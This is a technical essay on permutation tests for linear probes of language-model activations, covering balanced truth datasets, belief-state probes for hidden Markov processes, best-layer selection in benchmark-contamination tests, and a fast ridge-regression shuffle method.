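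Marks and Tegmark deliberately balanced their data sets. They wrote one true and one false statement for each city, and chose the false country with a probability equal to its frequency in the true statements. Otherwise a probe could have learned that statements ending in "China" are usually true, since China has many large cities. With the negated versions included, each city appears in two true and two false statements, and each country appears equally often in both. No single word predicts the label in the full data. But after a random split, a city or country name that appears more often in true statements in the training set appears more often in false ones in the test set, so a probe that relies on names tends to mislabel the test statements.

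Accuracy drops most for small groups of statements. If each statement has an 80% chance of being in the training set, a probe that uses only the city's name will be right about 16% of the time. Accuracy drops even further for statements and their negations, because they differ by one word and always have opposite labels. A probe that gives a held-out statement the label of its closest match in the training set will often copy the label of its negation.

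For the same reason, the rerun on 10,000 inputs was not a fair test of sample size. It also replaced statements about a few hundred cities, all in a fixed template, with random passages that had no built-in balance for each word. The larger sample probably helped, but 10,000 statements about 2,500 cities, four per city, would have had the same problem as the original data set.

The effect is most extreme in leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time for testing. With ten true and ten false statements, holding out a true one leaves nine true and ten false, so a rule that always picks the majority label will predict "false". The reverse happens when a false one is held out, so the rule is always wrong and scores 0%. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) credits this observation to Kohavi (1995).

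Real classifiers can also score 0%. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) tested several on three artificial data sets designed to produce below-chance results. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, did not exceed 50% with any number of folds and scored 0% with leave-one-out. A small neural network was over 90% accurate with few folds but fell well below 50% with more. The number of folds therefore also has to stay the same for every shuffle.

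### Which shuffles reproduce the bias

A permutation test can correct for this bias if the shuffled labels produce it too. They do if the researcher shuffles labels only within each topic, so that India always has five true and five false statements. If the researcher instead shuffles across the whole data set, India may get seven true statements and three false ones. The labels of India's training and test statements are then almost independent, and the average shuffled score returns to 50%.

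The difference can be large. Suppose each of 60 topics has ten statements, two of them held out, and a probe with no information about truth predicts each topic's majority label.

| | Mean shuffled accuracy | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles within topics | 28% | 3 points | 33% |
| Free shuffles | 50% | 5 points | 58% |

If another probe picks up some real information about truth and scores 45%, that score is far above what shuffles within topics are likely to produce, so p will be close to its minimum. With free shuffles, the same score is below average and p is about 0.86. The usual test for unusually high scores is therefore too strict with free shuffles and will miss real signals, though this bias won't produce false positives.

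In a test for unusually low scores, the uninformed probe's 28% would look misleadingly significant, because it is almost five standard deviations below the mean of the free shuffles. Two-sided tests have the same problem.

For Marks's statements, a suitable shuffle would decide at random for each city whether to reverse all four of its labels. Each city would still have two true and two false statements, each statement and its negation would still have opposite labels, and every country would stay balanced. These shuffles differ from the "balanced" permutations that Hemerik and Goeman warn against because they include the true labelling and every other labelling that the design allows. Researchers use restricted shuffles like these when labels depend on one another within groups.

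### The same bias in brain decoding

Researchers who decode brain recordings know the problem well, and Görgen and colleagues show it with a small example. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. The order is AB in two runs and BA in the other two, a standard precaution against order effects. Suppose the conditions don't affect the brain, but the measured signal is always 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second. Both conditions then average 15, and a t-test correctly finds no difference between them.

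A classifier tested with leave-one-run-out cross-validation scores 0%. When an AB run is the test set, the training set has one AB run and two BA runs. In most training runs, the 10 belongs to B and the 20 to A, so the classifier predicts B for the first test trial and A for the second, and both are wrong. The same happens in every fold. Balancing the orders over the whole experiment makes the t-test work, but it leaves each training set unbalanced, which makes the classifier fail.

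They also looked at what happens if the order is random in each run. The average accuracy over all possible orders is then 50%, as it is for free shuffles of the city labels, but three in eight experiments score 0%, half score 75% and one in eight scores 100%. The experiments that score 0% are exactly those whose order happens to be balanced. A researcher who compared a balanced experiment with all 16 possible orders would therefore be using the wrong null distribution.

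Görgen and colleagues say that adding participants or runs does not remove the bias, though adding many more data points per run would. They also demonstrate the bias on real recordings and warn that it can hide real effects. In their example, they solve the problem by holding out two runs at a time, one with each order, which gives exactly 50% in every experiment.

### Better splits

The same solution works for probes. If the researcher holds out one true and one false statement about India, four of each remain in the training set, and a probe that relies only on the topic scores 50%. Putting all four statements about a city on the same side of the split removes the problem for city names and negations, though countries may still need balancing.

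In the LessWrong thread, a commenter suggested drawing both the training set and the test set with replacement from the full data, for example 500 training statements and 100 test statements from each of the two data sets. The training and test sets would then be independent, but some statements would be in both. The commenter thought this overlap acceptable, but in this example about 28% of test statements would also be in the training set. A probe that memorised its training statements and guessed the rest would score about 64%. A permutation test would account for the overlap if the researcher shuffled the labels before drawing the samples, so that copies of a statement kept the same label, but the overlap would mean that the chance level was no longer 50%.

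Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the design variables instead of the real data, which would have revealed the problem before anyone computed an activation. For the city statements, this means giving the probe only the names of the city and country each statement mentions. These names contain no information about truth once every name is balanced, so a score far below 50% must come from the split.

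### When a low score is a real finding

A probe can also score below 50% because it has learned a real feature whose relation to truth reverses in the test set. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate in opposite directions for the plain city sentences and the negated ones. They suggest that these layers represent something like a close association between city and country, which correlates with truth in plain sentences such as "Calgary is in Canada" and with falsehood in negated ones such as "Calgary is not in Canada". The log probability that a larger model in the same family, LLaMA-2-70B, assigns to a statement shows the same reversal, correlating with truth at 0.85 for the plain sentences and −0.63 for the negated ones.

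A probe that learns this association from plain sentences should score below 50% on negated ones, and training it on more plain sentences would not help. Training on both plain and negated sentences would help, because the association would no longer predict the label. In the later layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the two directions align, which Marks and Tegmark interpret as a sign of a more abstract representation of truth.

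Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues later reproduced such a direction in a one-layer toy model, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements in the training text, telling true from false helps the model predict later words. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, and concluded that the directions for different tasks are at right angles. A probe trained on one task and tested on another would then tend to score around 50%, whereas a probe whose direction had reversed would score well below that.

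## Recovering belief states with a probe that has several outputs

A belief state is a list of probabilities describing what an ideal observer would know about a hidden process, so a probe needs several outputs to recover it. Permutation tests of such probes raise the questions of why a shuffle has to keep each vector of labels whole and how many dimensions a good score is evidence for.

### A process with three hidden states

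A hidden Markov model is a random process that emits symbols an observer can see and has states the observer cannot. At each step, the process moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. It then emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the state it is now in.

The Mess3 process has three states and emits the symbols A, B and C. It stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time. It then emits the symbol for its new state 85% of the time and each of the other two symbols 7.5% of the time.

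The belief vector contains the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Let η be the current belief, written as a row, and T⁽ˣ⁾ the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits x. After the symbol x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. In Mess3, an observer who has seen nothing starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After an A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A changes it to (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), rounded, whereas a B changes it to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

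Because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about the state. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal in this triangle, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

### A fractal in 64 dimensions

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next symbol of Mess3 sequences. The network had four layers of 64 dimensions and read up to ten symbols. They used least squares to fit a linear map from the final layer's activations h to the belief vector, b ≈ Wh + c, where W has three rows and 64 columns. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004.

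The fractal emerged gradually during training. Fitting the map to 20% of the inputs and testing it on the other 80% gave a similar error. They also shuffled the belief vectors among the inputs and refitted the map, 1,000 times. Shuffling keeps every belief vector, and therefore the fractal, but the refitted map sent all inputs to the center of the triangle, because a regression with no usable information predicts the mean. By symmetry, the mean belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This control addresses the objection that 64 dimensions leave enough freedom to project any cloud of points onto any shape.

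### The same idea in a pre-trained language model

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, looked for belief states in general-purpose language models, which had to work out the process from the symbols in the prompt. Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 2,048 dimensions. For each hidden Markov model, they generated 4,096 sequences, trained the probe on 80% of them and tested it on the rest.

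Their probe has two steps. PCA first reduces the activations to p components. Ridge regression then maps these p numbers to the belief vector:

b̂ = MUᵀ(h − h̄) + c.

Here U contains the directions of the components, h̄ is the mean activation vector, and M has one row for each output. The PCA step is meant to restrict the probe to features the network uses, because a probe of all 2,048 dimensions may find information that plays no role in the computation.

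For a process with three states, nine components were enough for a high held-out R² in the first few layers and in layers 20 to 26. With 243 components, the probe recovered the beliefs almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. The recovered triangle looked noisy even where R² was high. R² mainly reflects the large-scale arrangement of the points, so it can be close to one even if the finest detail of the fractal is missing.

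Even the probe with 243 components reads only two directions of the activations, because its three outputs add up to one and so can vary in only two ways. Adding components only widens the set of directions from which those two are chosen.

Dai and colleagues also ran a shuffle test. They shuffled the belief vectors among the training examples, refitted the probe with the same p and penalty, and scored it against the true beliefs of the test examples. Shuffling only the training labels is valid here because there is a single fixed split. They plot the resulting scores but don't give the values in the text, and they report neither the number of shuffles nor a p-value. However, the scores expected from noise are easy to estimate.

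### The R² of pure noise

If ordinary least squares fits a constant and p weights to n training examples whose labels are unrelated to the activations, the expected R² on the training data is p/(n − 1). This is because, after the constant is fitted, the labels can vary in n − 1 independent ways, and the weights can match p of them. For any distribution of labels, p/(n − 1) is the exact average over all shuffles, as long as no predictor is a linear combination of the others.

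On new examples, the weights fitted to noise make the predictions worse. For normally distributed predictors, the expected held-out R² is roughly −p/(n − p − 1). With p = 64:

| Training examples | Training R² under noise | Held-out R² under noise |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.64 | about −1.8 |
| 1,001 | 0.064 | about −0.07 |

The number of outputs does not appear in either formula. Each output has its own weights and the same expected R², so the average R² over outputs has that expected value too, although it varies less from shuffle to shuffle than the R² of a single output.

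These formulas explain why the shuffled fractal collapsed. Three symbols and ten positions allow 88,572 sequences, and a fifth of them is about 17,700. If each counts once, the expected training R² under shuffling is 64/17,713, or 0.004. The square root of R² is the ratio of the fitted points' spread to that of the real beliefs. Here it is about 6%, so the fitted points look like a dot at the center of the triangle.

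Dai and colleagues had about 3,277 training sequences. For a probe fitted at one position without a ridge penalty, the expected scores are:

| Components p | Training R² under noise | Held-out R² under noise |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| 243 | 0.07 | −0.08 |
| 2,048 | 0.63 | −1.7 |

The ridge penalty shrinks the weights and brings the held-out values closer to zero. An almost perfect R² with 243 components is therefore far beyond what shuffled labels could plausibly produce. A linear map flexible enough to fit any target would do well only on the training data, and its held-out R² under noise would be below zero. This undercuts the paper's reason for its test, which is that a high held-out R² does not rule out such a map.

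The formulas stop working when p reaches n − 1, because the regression can then fit any training labels exactly. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes probes fitted by ordinary least squares to 1,000 tokens and tested on 4,000. Many language models have more than 1,000 dimensions, so the training R² would be 1 for both true and shuffled beliefs. Standard software then picks the exact fit with the smallest weights. For uncorrelated predictors of equal variance, the held-out R² of this fit when the labels are noise is roughly −n/(p − n − 1), which is −10 for 1,100 dimensions and −0.3 for 4,096. Two models can therefore have very different chance levels on the same data, so each needs its own shuffles.

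Comparisons between layers have a similar problem. Shai and colleagues trained another network on a process called RRXOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR. They couldn't recover the belief states from any single layer, but they could from all layers together. Four layers provide four times as many predictors as one, which alone lowers the training error. Shuffling the belief states and refitting the probe, both for each single layer and for all layers together, would show how much of the improvement to expect from noise.

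### A significant probe that is worse than the mean

A negative held-out R² can be highly significant. With 64 predictors and 101 examples, the scores from shuffled labels center on about −1.8, so a probe that scores −0.5 may beat nearly all of them. The activations then contain information about the labels, but the mean still predicts the labels better than the probe does.

How much information does it take to do better than the mean? If the best possible linear map explains a share s of the variance, the fitted probe's expected held-out R² is roughly

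1 − (1 − s)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1).

This is zero when s = p/(n − 1), which is also the training R² under noise. With 64 predictors and 101 examples, the activations must explain 64% of the variance for the score to reach zero. A score of −0.5 corresponds to 46%, which is a strong relationship, so concluding from that score that the layer contains no information would be a serious mistake. More examples, fewer components or a ridge penalty would probably turn the score positive.

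### Keeping each vector whole

A shuffle should move each belief vector as a unit. Suppose two sequences have the beliefs (0.97, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Shuffling the coordinates separately could produce (0.97, 0.59, 0.05), which adds up to 1.61 and so is not a belief. The null hypothesis is only that the vectors are unrelated to the activations, so the shuffled data have to preserve the relations among the coordinates in the real data.

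Separate shuffles also make the null distribution too narrow. In Mess3, any two coordinates have a correlation of −0.5, because a higher probability for one state leaves less for the others. When the probe fits only noise, the training R² values of two outputs have a correlation of about 0.25 (the square of −0.5). If the score is the average R² of the three outputs, its standard deviation is 0.71 times that of a single output. Separate shuffles make the outputs independent, which lowers this factor to 0.58. A test at the 0.05 level would then give a false positive about 9% of the time.

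To combine the outputs into one score, Dai and colleagues divide the total squared error by the total variance, so states whose probabilities vary more get more weight. Averaging a separate R² for each output gives every state the same weight, and one output that hardly varies can dominate the average with a very negative value. R² becomes unreliable when the whole vector hardly varies, so they also report the mean squared error. In their shuffle test, the two scores give the same p-value because every shuffle uses the same test set, and so the same variance.

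### Which outputs, and how many dimensions

Rejecting the null hypothesis of the basic shuffle supports only the claim that the belief vector as a whole is related to the activations. The probe may be predicting a single coordinate and failing on the rest.

To find out which outputs the probe can predict, a researcher can keep the same whole-vector shuffles and compute a separate R² for each output. Testing several outputs requires a correction for multiple tests. A convenient correction is to record the highest R² among the outputs for each shuffle and compare each real R² with the distribution of these maxima. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this accounts for correlations between the outputs.

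Even if every output is significant, the activations may represent only one dimension of the belief. Suppose a network represents the probability of Mess3's first state exactly and nothing else about the belief. The best prediction for each of the other two states is then half of the remaining probability. The probe has an R² of 1 for the first output and 0.25 for each of the others. With enough data all three will be significant, even though the network represents only one of the belief triangle's two dimensions.

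In Mess3, the beliefs vary equally in all directions of the triangle, so a single dimension can explain at most half of their variance. This limit corresponds to an average R² of 0.5, the value in the example. A held-out R² well above 0.5 therefore rules out the possibility that the probe recovers only one dimension.

Other processes need a test of whether k dimensions predict better than k − 1. One way is to shuffle what remains after fitting the first k − 1:

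1. Fit the best linear map that reads only k − 1 directions of the activations, and keep its predictions and its errors.
2. Fit the best map that reads k directions, and record how much the held-out R² improves.
3. Shuffle the errors among the examples, each error vector as a unit, and add them to the predictions from step 1. This gives artificial labels that depend on only k − 1 directions of the activations.
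4. Fit both maps to the artificial labels and record the improvement again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and compare the real improvement with the artificial ones.

Shuffling the original labels wouldn't work, because it would also destroy the k − 1 dimensions that the null hypothesis allows. The test is only approximate, since the errors depend on the fitted map and are not exactly exchangeable. It works best when there are many more examples than predictors. With 64 predictors and 101 examples, the regression would fit at least 64% of the noise in the outputs it is trained on, so the artificial labels would contain too little noise.

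The shuffles used by Shai and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues do not test how many dimensions the belief occupies. The improvement from 9 to 243 components also does not show that the belief occupies more than two dimensions, because a single direction in the activations can be a mixture of hundreds of components.

### Shuffling features within a class

A probe can also read several features without using any relation between them. Ojala and Garriga proposed a second test for this case, which shuffles the features instead of the labels. The researcher shuffles each feature's values separately among the examples of each class. This keeps each feature's relation to the class but makes the features independent of one another within a class. If the classifier does significantly better on the real data than on the shuffled data, it must be using relations between features.

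For example, suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and u is noise with a standard deviation of 3. One feature equals y + u and another equals u. A linear classifier can subtract the second from the first and be right every time. Shuffling within classes breaks the match between the two noise terms, so the second feature becomes useless and accuracy falls to about 63%. A label shuffle would lower accuracy to 50%, which would show that the features are informative but not that the classifier needs both.

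Relations between features can also lower a classifier's accuracy. If both features equal y + u, the second adds no information and accuracy is 63%. Shuffling each feature within classes makes the noise in the two features independent, so it partly averages out and accuracy rises to 68%. A high p-value therefore does not mean that the features are independent.

The test's result on activations depends on what the researcher counts as a feature. Individual activations and principal components describe the same vectors, but shuffling the activations within classes destroys different relations than shuffling the components. The test also requires groups of examples with the same label. RRXOR has only 36 different belief vectors, so each can serve as a class. In Mess3, few sequences share a belief, so a researcher would first have to group sequences with similar beliefs.

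### Recovering a shape and computing it

The recovered triangle could pass all these tests even if the network does not compute beliefs. Dai and colleagues point out that the activations and the beliefs both depend entirely on the symbols. A probe can therefore beat the shuffles by reading recent symbols that the network has merely copied.

For Mess3 sequences of two symbols, a linear probe given only the symbol in each position, with no network involved, predicts the beliefs with an R² above 0.99. Longer sequences are harder for such a probe. After AA, replacing a third A with a B lowers the probability of the first state by 0.45, but after AB the same replacement lowers it by 0.81. The probe adds up a separate contribution from each position, so it cannot reproduce both changes. A fractal can also appear without Bayesian updating, since a weighted sum of the symbols, in which each symbol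 counts half as much as the one after it, traces out the Sierpinski triangle. The close match to the particular fractal of Mess3 is therefore better evidence of Bayesian updating than the presence of a fractal.

A high R² may also come solely from the next-symbol predictions that the network was trained to make. In Mess3, the probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 + 0.659b₁, where b₁ is the probability of the first state, and the same holds for B and C with the other two states. Beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are therefore linear functions of each other, and *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* notes that no linear probe can tell them apart.

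In other processes, different beliefs can lead to the same next-symbol predictions. One such process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. After 01, an observer knows that the random bit comes next. After 10, the observer doesn't know the position in the cycle, but 0 and 1 are again equally likely. RRXOR has many such cases, and Shai and colleagues used it to measure the distances between a network's representations of pairs of beliefs. The true distances between beliefs explained these with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol predictions. This is much stronger evidence for belief states than the Mess3 fractal. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* extends the comparison to 40 hidden Markov models and finds that the probes' advantage over the controls is largest where theory predicts it should be.

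*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses specially trained networks as controls. Its main network learned from text in which a hidden variable moves around a ring of eight states, always to a neighboring state. One control network learned from text without this variable. Another learned from text in which the variable jumps to any of the other seven states with equal probability. If a probe did as well on this second control as on the main network, it would probably be detecting the eight states themselves, and its success would not show that the main network had learned how they follow one another. Shuffling the labels cannot make this distinction because it removes both kinds of information.

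A failed probe is not conclusive either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also acknowledge that they had not tested whether their own networks do Bayesian updates.

To test whether the network uses the information, Dai and colleagues changed its activations and checked whether its prediction changed accordingly. They took pairs of sequences with different most likely states. In the network's run on one sequence, they copied in the other sequence's whole activation vector, copied in only its leading components, or made the smallest change that would turn the probe's output into the other belief. All three interventions worked in the later layers of Qwen3-1.7B.

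But for a process that changes state slowly and emits noisy symbols, copying even the whole vector failed in layers 0 to 2, although the probe's R² was already high there. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicts these sequences poorly, the probe also had a high R², but no intervention worked. A probe for bigram predictions, which depend only on the last symbol, also did well on the slow process, but changing what it read had almost no effect on the output.

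They conclude that language models only approximate optimal inference on these sequences, using statistics of a limited number of recent symbols. This is compatible with an almost perfect R² for the exact beliefs, because a good approximation is highly correlated with the quantity it approximates.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests the directions recovered from the original Mess3 network by intervening on them, which Shai and colleagues had not done. Mess3 suits this test because the correct prediction for any belief is known exactly. If an intervention raises the probability of the first state from 0.2 to 0.8, the predicted probability of an A should rise from 0.25 to 0.64. According to the paper's subtitle, "unregularized probes favor intervention-unfaithful features". This may be because least squares without a penalty can put large weights on directions in which the activations hardly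 vary. Such weights can improve the fit, but changing the activations along those directions may have little effect on the network's predictions.

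## Choosing the best layer in a test for benchmark contamination

A language model may do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the questions, which is called contamination. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) uses probes to look for contamination. If familiar text leaves a trace in a model's activations, a probe should be able to distinguish questions the model has seen from similar ones it hasn't. Nobody knows in advance which layer would contain such a trace, so the obvious approach is to probe every layer and report the best result. The best of many layers scores above 50% even when the labels are noise, so the permutation test has to allow for the choice of layer.

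### Suspect and fresh questions

The test compares a suspect set of benchmark questions with a reference set that the model was not trained on. The probe is a ridge regression that predicts which set each question comes from. Its score is balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two sets, which is 0.5 for guessing even if the sets differ in size. The probe uses activations from the question only, because contamination makes a model better at answering, and a probe that also used the answer might detect the model's competence instead of its familiarity with the question.

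The two sets may also differ in the text itself. WikiMIA, a common test set in this field, compares Wikipedia text from before a model's training cutoff with later text, so the topics differ. Braun therefore trains a second probe on nuisance features, which describe the text without drawing on the audited model's memory. They include the average of the word embeddings, the frequencies of short character strings, simple counts such as length, and the probability that an independent language model assigns to the text.

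The excess separability of a layer is the balanced accuracy of its probe minus that of the nuisance probe. The natural test statistic is the largest excess over all layers ℓ:

T = max over ℓ of (BA_ℓ − BA_nuis).

For each shuffle, the researcher recomputes both accuracies and takes the maximum again. The p-value is the usual (1 + b)/(B + 1). Braun defines this test but, after trying it on simulated data, rejects it because of the nuisance features. Taking the maximum over layers is still sound and useful in any probing study that reports a best layer.

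### The best of 24 layers

Suppose a model has 24 layers and the labels carry no information. Each layer's AUROC then has a mean of 0.50 and, with 100 positive and 100 negative test examples, a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 24 is on average 0.578, or 1.95 standard deviations above the mean.

If a researcher picks the best layer with the true labels and then shuffles the labels for that layer only, the test compares the best of 24 scores with a null distribution for a single score. Under the null hypothesis, one layer has a 5% chance of scoring above 0.566, but the best of 24 has a 71% chance (1 − 0.95²⁴) if the scores are independent. This faulty test would give a best score of 0.60 a p-value of 0.006, when the correct value is 0.14.

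As with Alve's eight candidate methods, every shuffle has to include the search for the best layer. For each shuffle, the researcher records the highest score from any layer.

Each shuffle must also use the same reordering of the labels at every layer. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* describes a similar practice in brain imaging, where researchers permute complete images to preserve the dependence between locations. The layers of a transformer also depend on one another, because each adds to the output of the one before. If the null scores of every pair of layers have a correlation of ρ, the average gain from choosing the best layer is √(1 − ρ) times the gain for independent layers.

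| Correlation between layers | Expected best score | 95th percentile of best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.578 | 0.614 |
| 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.608 |
| 0.8 | 0.535 | 0.596 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.566 |

Shuffling separately for each layer would give roughly the threshold in the first row, whatever the real correlation, so the test would be too strict. The Bonferroni correction has the same weakness because its threshold is about 0.615 in every row.

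Comparing each layer's real score with the shuffled maxima gives that layer a corrected p-value, as it did for each output of a belief-state probe. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA* credits this method to Westfall and Young. The method limits the probability of even one false positive among the layers, because a false positive occurs only if the highest null score exceeds the threshold.

Testing the maximum over layers also requires fewer shuffles than a Bonferroni correction. With 24 layers, the Bonferroni-corrected p-value needs at least 479 shuffles to reach 0.05, while the p-value for the maximum needs at least 19.

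### Shuffled probes at their best layers

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) show in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* how much the choice of layer can matter with real activations. They trained probes on four language models to predict whether the answer to a medical exam question was correct. A language model had rewritten each question and answer in textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial styles. They trained the probes on 400 questions in textbook style and tested them on 100 other questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer.

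They probed every second layer and reported the best one for each combination of model and style, choosing it on the test set. As a control, they shuffled the training labels and refitted the probes. The shuffled probes had a mean AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, which the paper describes as a collapse to near chance. But the real scores come from the best layers, so they should be compared with the shuffled probes' best layers. The AUROCs of the shuffled probes' best layers range from 0.497 to 0.622 over the 16 combinations, with a mean of 0.557.

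The models have 120 layers in total, so probing every second layer in four styles gives about 240 scores. The highest of 240 independent null scores with a standard deviation of 0.04 would average 0.61, so the 0.622 is not a sign of a problem.

In textbook style, the real scores are 0.733 to 0.802, much too high for the choice of layer to explain. The results for clinical notes are less clear. The real best-layer scores there are 0.608, 0.614, 0.623 and 0.681, and the shuffled ones range from 0.546 to 0.612. For the best of 15 independent layers, the 95th percentile under noise is about 0.61, so three of the four real scores are close to the threshold. Correlation between layers would lower that threshold somewhat. Mishra and colleagues report neither the number of shuffles nor a p-value. The appendix also compares the shuffled scores with real ones of 0.71 to 0.77, which seem to come from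 an earlier evaluation with more test items. A few hundred shuffles, with the best layer recorded each time, would show whether each model's score beats chance.

The choice of layer also affects their main finding, that probes trained on textbook style lose little accuracy in other styles. The mean loss in AUROC is 0.095 when they choose the best layer separately for each style, and 0.160 when they choose one layer per model from the textbook scores alone. Selecting the best of 15 independent null scores gains about 0.07, so much of this 0.065 difference could be luck, although some layers may really work better for certain styles.

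### Token positions, penalties and ranks

Researchers usually choose more than the layer. A researcher who tries 24 layers, five token positions, four penalties and three values of k has 1,440 combinations. If their null scores were independent, with the same standard deviation of 0.04, the best would average about 0.63. The real average is lower because many combinations give almost the same probe, and the researcher can estimate it by repeating the whole search on each shuffle. The repeated search has to include combinations that the researcher tried and abandoned, because the researcher would have reported a good result from any of them.

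A plain maximum works best when all settings have similar null distributions, but the null distribution of held-out R² depends on the size of the probe. In the belief-state example, the expected R² under noise was −0.003 with nine components and −0.08 with 243, so the highest shuffled score would nearly always come from a small probe. The test would still be valid, but it could miss a signal that only a larger probe can detect. One solution is to rank each setting's real score among its own shuffled scores, do the same for every shuffled labelling, and use the best rank as the test statistic. Under noise, every setting is then equally likely to give the best rank.

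Another solution is to choose the settings on part of the training data and score only the chosen settings on the test set. That score is free of selection bias because the choice didn't use the test labels. In cross-validation, the permutation test still has to repeat the choice within every training set for each shuffle of the labels.

### One multiplication per shuffle

A search over layers makes refitting on each shuffle expensive, but for ridge regression there is a shortcut. Let X be the table of training activations in one fold, with one row per example, and y the training labels. The fitted weights are

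w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where λ is the penalty and I the identity matrix. The prediction for a held-out example with activations h is therefore

hᵀw = [hᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ] y.

The part in square brackets is a row of numbers, one for each training example, that doesn't depend on the labels. The probe multiplies each number by that example's label and adds up the results. Suppose each example has one activation, the two training examples have activations 1 and 2, and λ is 5. Then XᵀX is 1² + 2² = 5, and the prediction for a held-out example with activation 3 is 3(y₁ + 2y₂)/(5 + 5), or 0.3y₁ + 0.6y₂. With the labels +1 and −1, the prediction is −0.3. We can swap the labels and get +0.3 without refitting the probe.

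Doing this for every example gives a square matrix Π with one row per example. An entry is zero when its row and column belong to the same fold, so no label contributes to the prediction for its own example. The held-out predictions are Πy for the original labels y and Πy* for shuffled labels y*. These are exactly the predictions that refitting the probe in every fold would give.

For two sets of 1,000 questions and 2,048 dimensions, Braun needed 6.51 seconds to build the matrix and 1.19 milliseconds for each shuffle. At that rate, 2,000 shuffles take 2.4 seconds, compared with a projected 1.9 hours for refitting. Searching 24 layers in each of 1,000 shuffles would take about half a minute once the matrices exist. Memory can be a problem, since storing all the matrices for 49 layers, 3,000 examples and five random divisions into folds would take 17.6 gigabytes. Processing one layer at a time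 reduces this to 0.36 gigabytes, but the researcher then has to save the shuffled labellings, use the same ones at every layer, and take each shuffle's maximum across layers at the end.

The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, which Mishra and colleagues used. Its weights are not a linear function of the labels, so each new labelling requires a new fit.

It also fails if the researcher tunes λ with the labels, because each shuffle then needs its own λ. Braun describes Π as independent of the labels but also chooses λ on an inner split of the training data, which is a contradiction if the inner choice uses the labels. The researcher can avoid the problem by fixing λ in advance, or by building a matrix for each candidate λ, including for the inner folds, and choosing again for each shuffle. With five candidates, the second option takes roughly five times as much computation for the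 outer folds, plus the computation for the inner ones, but still needs no refitting.

Stratified folds, which are balanced by class, are another obstacle. The researcher can either assign the folds without looking at the labels or keep the stratified folds and shuffle labels only within each fold. Shuffling within folds preserves each fold's class counts, so the folds and Π can stay as they are.

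### No difference or no excess

The null hypothesis in Braun's paper is that the suspect and reference sets are exchangeable given the nuisance features. That is, the activations may separate the sets, but only as far as differences in the text allow. The permutation test, however, shuffles labels freely among all the questions, which breaks the labels' connection to the text as well as to the activations.

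Suppose the model has seen none of the questions, but the suspect ones are longer. The activation probe gets 65% by using length. The nuisance probe gets only 57%, because its input contains thousands of irrelevant features besides length, so the excess is eight points. With shuffled labels, length no longer predicts anything, so both probes score around 50% and the excess is close to zero. The eight-point excess will therefore look significant even without contamination.

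Braun's simulations show this failure. The simulated activations had 96 dimensions. The sets differed only in surface features, so every rejection at the 0.05 level was a false positive.

| Nuisance features | Nuisance accuracy | False positives, largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53% |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 98.8% |

The paper attributes the errors to the size of the nuisance probe, which detects the surface difference less reliably when it has more features to fit. This makes the excess positive. The test then rejects because the free shuffles remove the surface difference that the larger nuisance probe fails to capture. The recommended nuisance features include thousands of character strings, so a real audit would resemble the case in the last row.

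Free shuffles therefore test "no difference at all" between the sets. Subtracting the nuisance accuracy makes the statistic less sensitive to differences in the text, but the shuffles still represent the same null hypothesis. To test "no excess", the shuffles would have to keep the relation between labels and text, for example by moving labels only among questions matched on length.

Regression has similar methods for nuisance variables. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, study permutation tests that are approximate when there are nuisance variables and require exchangeable or symmetric errors. Set labels don't fit this requirement well. If a question has a 90% chance of being suspect given its text, its error is +0.1 or −0.9. If the chance is 50%, the error is +0.5 or −0.5. Swapping these errors between questions would create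 impossible labels.

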